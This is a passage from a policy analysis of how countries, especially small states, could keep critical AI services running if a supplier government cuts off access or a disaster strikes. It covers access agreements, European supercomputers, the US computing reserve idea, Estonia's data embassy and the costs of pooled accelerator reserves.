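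Even an unreliable promise has some value. Suppose a country puts the yearly chance of a general security scare like June's at 5 per cent, and the chance of a cutoff during a dispute with the United States at 2 per cent. It expects Washington to keep the promise in four out of five scares, but in only one out of ten such disputes. The promise then reduces the yearly chance of losing the service from 7 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

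A reserve that costs $21 million a year and avoids a $350 million loss is worth having if the yearly chance of an interruption is above 6 per cent. The other government's promise not to cut off service would bring the chance below that, so the country might decide against the reserve. But nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from disputes, in which the other government might threaten a cutoff to win concessions. The calculation leaves out the cost of those concessions, as well as fires and technical faults.

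A useful agreement would have to bind the supplier's government as well as the developer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models. The agreement should name the services it covers, set a notice period that applies even to urgent orders, and let critical operators keep using their existing version during a dispute between the governments. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend a right to buy a substitute.

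Physical damage is an easier case. If a missile hits a data centre in a dependent country, the supplier's government has little reason to stop local banks from using the same model elsewhere. The banks' problem is finding spare accelerators, so they need reserved capacity in a distant region as well as permission to use it.

### Could mutual dependence make the promise credible?

A supplier country is more likely to keep a promise if it would lose a lot by breaking it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to ASML, the Dutch world leader in machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates chip manufacturing. They also note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

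These threats would take effect too slowly. Washington can stop an AI service the same evening, but if the Netherlands banned sales of new ASML machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had. Refusing to repair those machines would do harm sooner, but it would also hurt ASML. Taiwan is unlikely to threaten the United States at all because it depends on American weapons for its defence. The prospect of lost revenue did not stop the US government from issuing the June order, which cost Anthropic sales at home and abroad.

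Mutual dependence is more likely to shorten a cutoff of AI services than to prevent one. A country or bloc with leverage may need a fallback that lasts only until its pressure starts to work. Most small states lack that leverage alone and would have to negotiate through a group such as the EU.

The developer could also install a licensed copy of its model on machines that local staff control, though developers have good reason to worry about theft of the weights. The copy could physically keep running even if Washington broke its promise. The local operator might still face legal trouble, because the June directive required a licence even for transfers within a foreign country, but it would have time to argue its case, which users of a remote service did not have.

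Access agreements matter most for cyber defence, because open-weight models are furthest behind there. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes European allies demanding access to American models while building their own defensive AI. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the problem for Britain, which has strong research and public computers, is now mainly diplomatic. More British accelerators would keep routine work going but would not give Britain the newest American model.

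### European supercomputers in an emergency

European countries already share supercomputers. The EU programme EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, helps pay for machines such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. It is also setting up "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with help for researchers and companies. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that, as of August 2025, the EU planned 15 AI Factories by 2026 and nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity.

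An American order probably would not shut down these machines, because European institutions operate them. They are also spread across several countries, so a single fire or missile strike could not destroy them all.

It would be hard to move a bank's work onto shared supercomputers in a hurry. Researchers, public bodies and companies apply for computing time, and companies have to publish their results, but a bank can't publish how it screens payments. Supercomputers also usually run jobs from a queue, whereas a payment-screening tool has to return answers within seconds, all day.

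EuroHPC has an emergency rule. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU can ask the programme's executive director to grant direct computing access for work the EU considers essential to emergency services, crisis management or security. Keeping payments or electricity running would probably qualify. However, the rule applies only to the EU's share of computing time, and participating countries decide how to use their own shares. The rule could also give a grid operator priority, but it doesn't provide a reserve of machines with a tested model already loaded.

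The planned gigafactories could be more suitable, since they are meant for industry and will be far larger. One per cent of a site with 100,000 processors would be 1,000 processors, more than twice the 384 accelerators in the reserve for twenty institutions. Governments could require the companies building the sites to reserve that much for critical services in return for public money. Such a condition would be much easier to agree before construction than during an emergency.

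The agreement would also have to bind the host country. As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, Germany and France restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment, even to other EU members, because their own hospitals were short. A government that hosts a shared supercomputer could similarly be tempted to reserve it for domestic use if its own banks and hospitals had lost their AI service.

### The American computing reserve

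In March 2020, US government agencies, companies and universities formed a consortium that lent supercomputers to Covid-19 researchers. It had a working system within a week, and it eventually grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. But the work overloaded staff and delayed other science, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), which proposed a permanent reserve of computing power.

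The reserve would mostly have consisted of agreements to use existing computers, much as the American military can call on civilian aircraft in a war. A programme office would write the conditions for activating it in different kinds of crisis. When such a crisis occurred, the office would request activation and a separate federal body would approve it. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve in an unforeseen crisis. The plan called for at least one exercise a year.

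Its estimated cost was $2 million a year for the office, $2 million for software to connect the computers, and 20 per cent of what an agency spent on computing. The 20 per cent would pay for extra capacity that the agency could use in normal times. In return, the agency would give up a much larger share of its machines in an emergency.

This is good value for a country that is buying research computers anyway. If it planned to buy 1,920 accelerators, buying 20 per cent more would add 384 and cost about $15 million, at $40,000 each. Researchers would use the extra accelerators most of the time.

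In 2021 the government was still planning to set up a working group, hold events and build relationships with other reserves. Nagar and Eaves do not mention the reserve in their 2025 survey of American public computing, which suggests that it had not become a major programme. The programmes they describe mainly serve research. The best known, the NAIRR pilot, offered computing power equal to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. The reserve for twenty institutions would need about 8 per cent of that number.

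The American plan would need several changes to keep AI services running. It was meant for researchers who submitted proposals, but a power company that needs a schedule right away can't wait to go through that process. Critical institutions would need approval, secure connections and tested software in advance. The reserve would also need stored model weights and an agreed order of priority among users.

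One response to the government's consultation warned that an emergency could disable the computers that make up the reserve. A dependent country could also lose its reserve for legal reasons. If the reserve consists of promises from American cloud companies, a single order from Washington could stop both the usual service and the reserve.

### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia, which has 1.4 million people and a border with Russia, keeps copies of important government databases, including its population and land registers, in Luxembourg. Under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017, Estonia controls the servers holding the copies, and Luxembourg treats the space they occupy much like an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

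This is strong protection against physical damage, because Luxembourg is more than 1,500 kilometres from Tallinn. It also depends on Luxembourg keeping a promise, but that promise is easier to keep than a promise to supply AI, because Luxembourg mainly has to leave the machines alone and keep the electricity on. Luxembourg would also gain very little by breaking it.

But Luxembourg's legal protection does not bind the United States. If a data embassy used a closed American model through a remote service, an American order to cut off access would stop the model there just as it would in Tallinn. To avoid this, the embassy would need its own copy of the model weights, its own accelerators and spare parts, and staff who could run the system from anywhere.

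A large model would also need a room that can supply more power, because a group of 64 accelerators draws roughly 80 to 115 kilowatts, far more than a few database racks. A single machine like the one in the Lisbon test would be easier to fit and would sit next to the data it had to search.

### Why pooling helps small states more than large ones

Suppose a small state's essential work needs 6,000 tokens a second, a tenth of the demand in the earlier costing. It must still buy a whole group of 64 accelerators for each of two sites, although one group can produce 20,000 tokens a second. It also needs most of the same staff. The table compares what ten such states would spend if they built separately with what they would spend if they built together, using the earlier prices and a staff of twenty for each reserve. It leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of preparing institutions.

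| Arrangement | Accelerators in total | Cost to each state over five years | Essential work it can run if all ten states need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state builds its own reserve | 1,280 | $23 million | All |
| Ten states share a reserve sized for ten | 384 | $3.9 million | All |
| Ten states share a reserve sized for three | 128 | $2.3 million | A third |

Sharing a reserve saves each state about $19 million, even if the reserve is large enough for all of them to use at once. The states save money by filling machines that one small state would leave mostly empty, and by hiring one team instead of ten. A small state acting alone could spend less if 16 accelerators at each site proved fast enough, but it would still pay $15 million for staff. Pooling may be the only way many small states can afford to run a large model.

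The usual objection to shared capacity is that it runs out when several members need it at the same time, and this is true of the reserve sized for three states. An American order would hit all ten members on the same day. Each would get a third of what it needed, or two-thirds if they also used the second site, which would leave them without a backup in a fire. The smaller reserve saves each state only another $1.6 million, too little to justify that risk. Each member should own a fixed share that the others can borrow when it is idle but must return as soon as the owner needs it.

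Large states gain much less from sharing. A country that needs 60,000 tokens a second already fills three groups at each site. If it joined another country of the same size, the two together would still need 768 accelerators, and each would save only about $7.5 million on staff over five years, out of a total of $104 million. A large state may reasonably decide that undisputed control is worth that much. It could still rent spare capacity to smaller neighbours. The rent would help pay for the reserve, but the neighbours would depend on another government.

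Even a small state in a well-run pool needs some backup capacity of its own. A cut cable could separate it from the shared machines, and its partners could take days to agree on who gets to use them first. Older software, trained staff and perhaps one small local model would cover such interruptions.
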